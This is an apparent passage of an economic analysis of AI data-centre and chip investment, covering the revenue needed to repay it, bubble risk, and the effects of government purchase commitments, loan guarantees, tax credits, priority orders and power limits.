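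Shareholders are becoming less patient. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Chittum reports that investors were worried about search, where growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and that some feared AI was replacing it. If they are right, AI is weakening one of the businesses that pay for it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that his company could fund its plan.

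### The revenue that would repay the spending

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn calculates how much customers must eventually pay for one year's investment. He starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the pace projected for the fourth quarter, about $375 billion a year. He doubles this to $750 billion to include buildings, power and other equipment, then doubles it again so that the cloud company and the AI company can keep half of what customers pay. This brings the total to $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment. The $750 billion is close to what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

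Adding a return on the money gives a similar answer. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion in the same proportions as Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter, with 65% going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres that last 20 years. Google expects to use its servers and networking equipment for six years. To recover the money with a 10% annual return, the owners need about $139 billion a year while the servers last. If customers pay twice that, as Cahn assumes, they pay about $280 billion a year, compared with $250 billion a year for Cahn's $1.5 trillion spread over six years.

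That covers only the equipment bought in 2026. Goldman Sachs uses analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales to project that annual AI investment will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If it grows at a constant rate, the six years add up to about $6.9 trillion, and on the same assumptions customers would have to pay about $2.6 trillion a year by 2032. A Columbia Business School model gives almost the same ratio of annual revenue to total investment. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), the model finds that nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032 would need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year once the capacity matures.

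The consultancy Bain gives a much higher figure. It estimates that AI companies would need $6 trillion in annual revenue by 2031, with annual spending heading for $1.5 trillion (Udinmwen, 2026, *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse*). Bain had previously estimated $2 trillion a year by 2030, to support annual spending of more than $500 billion (Tom's Hardware, *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*). In both estimates, revenue is about four times spending, as if companies could reinvest only a quarter of their revenue.

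The two approaches estimate the revenue needed for different outcomes. At $2.6 trillion, investors get their money back with a reasonable return. At $6 trillion, companies can go on spending $1.5 trillion a year from their revenue without straining their finances. Falling short of $6 trillion would slow the building of new capacity but would not necessarily ruin anyone.

According to McGeever (2026), in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, the uses Bain can identify today would bring in only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. That falls short of even the lower figure. The research firm Gartner estimates that data centres need to earn a total of $8.5 trillion by 2030 but will earn at most $3.6 trillion, according to Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. If Gartner's total includes equipment bought in 2029, the 2030 deadline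 is harsh, because that equipment will have had little time to earn anything.

It is hard to judge whether revenue can grow that much. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year by the end of October. If total spending on AI services is now three times that, it would have to grow by about 49% a year for six years to reach $2.6 trillion, or by 90% a year for five years to reach Bain's $6 trillion. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so 49% a year doesn't look absurd, though few industries have grown that fast for that long from such a large base.

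These estimates may also overstate how much AI services need to earn, because some of the compute earns money in other ways. Google and Meta use a lot of it to run search and choose advertisements. A list of uses drawn up in 2026 will also miss products that nobody has thought of yet.

New uses will have to arrive soon, however. Streaming video came about a decade after American companies laid their fibre, and the trenches were still there. Owners who expect to use their servers for six years can't wait that long. If the servers earn money for only three years, the owners of the equipment bought in 2026 need $221 billion a year instead of $139 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand are not yet slowing the American economy but could put it at risk in the medium term.

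If demand for AI compute disappoints, the short life of servers would help investors, because a glut would shrink as the servers wore out, whereas the railways and fibre stayed in place and kept prices low. But it is a concern for forecasts of AI progress, because the stock of compute would start to shrink within a few years if companies stopped buying.

Much of the revenue also has to come through a few labs. If Anthropic's compute bill, about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $160 billion by late 2027. That is more than the $139 billion a year that the owners need to earn on everything the four companies spend in 2026, before paying for electricity and staff. But Anthropic has committed only $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, and the rest depends on how fast its sales grow.

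### Is it a bubble?

Economists usually call something a bubble when its price is higher than its expected future earnings can justify. Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* that AI as a whole can't be judged a bubble or not, because the companies differ so much. As of May 2026, they thought sales and high profit margins gave real support to the prices of the largest public suppliers of AI infrastructure. They saw signs of a bubble in the prices of private AI labs, in application companies with thin profits, and in speculative data-centre projects.

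Wang and Chen's evidence is mostly about share prices, which can fall without stopping construction. Companies can also build too much when share prices are reasonable. Wang and Chen cite earlier research which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return, so an investor can buy into the boom knowing that it may end badly. For the growth of compute, it matters more whether the cloud companies will keep ordering after a crash. Most of them have income from other businesses, but a neocloud whose bonds yield 15% may not be able to keep ordering.

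Growth in computing power is likely to slow even without a crash. Suppose computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year. To keep the computing power sold growing 2.5-fold a year until 2029, the four largest spenders would have to raise their capital expenditure from $730 billion to about $3.4 trillion, roughly a tenth of the present American economy. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would make the computing power sold grow about twofold that year. Goldman Sachs projects that spending will grow by about 16% a year after 2026, in which case computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. METR's forecast of AI progress assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Private investors look unlikely to fund that unless revenue does much better than Bain expects or chips improve faster.

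Software could make up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### What a purchase commitment would change

A government that wanted faster growth in compute would get the most from a promise to buy chips or wafers, because fabs take the longest to build and TSMC is reluctant to build more of them. Bajarin thought in January 2026 that TSMC could have used three or four more. Suppose the government promised to cover any losses from a shortage of orders at four new fabs for their first five years. A fab running at full capacity might bring in $12 billion a year in revenue, based on Samsung's planned wafer output in Texas and a price of $20,000 a wafer. Using Bajarin's estimate of fixed costs, each fab would lose $3 billion to $3.6 billion a year at half capacity.

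The promise would then cost the government $60 billion to $72 billion in a lasting slump, and more if wafer prices also fell. If the chance of such a slump were 30%, the average cost would be about $20 billion, half of what the CHIPS Act set aside for grants. The government would pay nothing if the fabs stayed full. But a fab begun in early 2027 would not reach full output before 2030, so the promise would not increase the supply of chips until then.

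The cloud companies have more customers than they can serve, so a government order for compute today would mostly take capacity away from someone else. A standby promise to buy only what others leave unsold, like the one Nvidia has given CoreWeave, would be more useful. Extending such a promise to the whole industry would be very expensive. If companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the owners will need about $190 billion a year to recover it with a 10% return. A slump that left half of that capacity unsold could cost the government $95 billion a year, for one year's construction alone. The promise would also remove much of the companies' reason to be careful. In return, the government would get compute it could use for research or defence, which makes it better placed than Nvidia to be the buyer of last resort.

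A government contract would give an AI lab a customer whose income doesn't depend on AI, but it would have to be very large to matter. An extra $10 billion would close less than a fifth of the gap between what Anthropic owes for compute in the year after September 2026 and the revenue it had under contract at the end of that month.

### What a loan guarantee would change

Loan guarantees would help neoclouds most. CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15% in October 2026, while IREN paid about 7% on the debt behind its Microsoft contract. For a data centre that costs $44 million a megawatt and is financed entirely with debt, that gap adds about $3.5 million a megawatt in interest each year, more than a third of what Microsoft pays IREN.

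Neoclouds could use the guarantee to borrow within months. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and while chips are scarce, cheaper loans would mostly affect who gets them. Total chip supply would grow only if the guarantee persuaded chipmakers that demand would last.

The guarantee could cost the government little or a great deal. Suppose it covers $100 billion of debt, and in a slump every borrower defaults and the equipment sells for 35% of its cost, the average Kermani and Ma found for fixed assets in liquidation. The government would lose $65 billion. If the chance of a slump is 30%, the average loss is about $20 billion. Because the loans would fail together, the government could not rely on profits from good loans to cover bad ones unless it charged a substantial fee.

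Guarantees would matter less to the large cloud companies, which can still borrow cheaply, and to TSMC and Intel, which have plenty of cash. Guaranteeing a lab's rent would work faster, because the lab could sign larger leases as soon as the landlord's lenders accepted the government's credit in place of the lab's. The government would then take over the risk that Nvidia carries in Ohio. Nvidia profits from the chips it sells for the site, but the government would profit only if it negotiated a fee or a shareholding.

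### What a tax credit would change

OpenAI asked for the 35% tax credit for chip factories to be extended to data centres. If Congress agreed and all of the $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 qualified, the extension would cost about $256 billion for that year alone, more than six times the CHIPS Act's grants. The true cost would be lower because some of the spending is abroad.

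The credit would reduce the $139 billion a year that the owners need by about a third. They would probably order more chips as soon as the law passed. But supply is limited for several years, so much of the money would go to Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers through higher prices. Carpinelli and colleagues also point out that the United States imports a large share of its AI hardware, so part of the subsidy would go to factories abroad. Labs would benefit only if the owners lowered rents, which they have little reason to do in a shortage.

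For fabs, Congress could extend the tax credit's deadline beyond 31 December 2026. On four new American fabs at about $30 billion each, the credit would come to about $42 billion. The government would pay that even if demand stayed strong, so a promise to cover losses would cost less on average. Such a promise would also address the risk that actually worries TSMC. But a tax credit is easier to administer, and Congress knows roughly what it will cost.

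### What priority orders would change

Priority orders could take effect within weeks and would cost the Treasury almost nothing. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could require American suppliers to serve chosen data centres or fabs first. Companies with lower priority would wait longer, as patients did when vaccine makers had priority for supplies. Suppliers who can't raise their prices also have less reason to expand.

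A priority order increases the total supply only if one missing part is holding up everything else. This does happen with AI chips. According to Epoch AI, production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves. But most suppliers of these are in Taiwan and South Korea, where American law can't give any buyer priority. The US government has more power over American makers of transformers, gas turbines and some chipmaking tools. A lab or cloud company that got priority with those makers could gain a lot, mainly at the expense of its rivals.

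### What would still be in short supply

Money and firm orders would do little to increase the electricity supply in the short run. The AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 would draw about 2 gigawatts at full load. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of chips by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other equipment, which brings the total to about 5 gigawatts. If the power of the chips sold kept doubling every year, those sold in the third quarter of 2028 would need more than 40 gigawatts, compared with about 30 for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

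The government can help by approving power lines and power plants faster, as it has begun to do, without guaranteeing anyone's demand. Fabs are limited instead by the supply of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and ASML would need years and firm orders of its own to make many more. If governments backed more fabs than ASML could equip, the fabs would compete for the same machines, and the public money would raise machine prices before it increased chip production.
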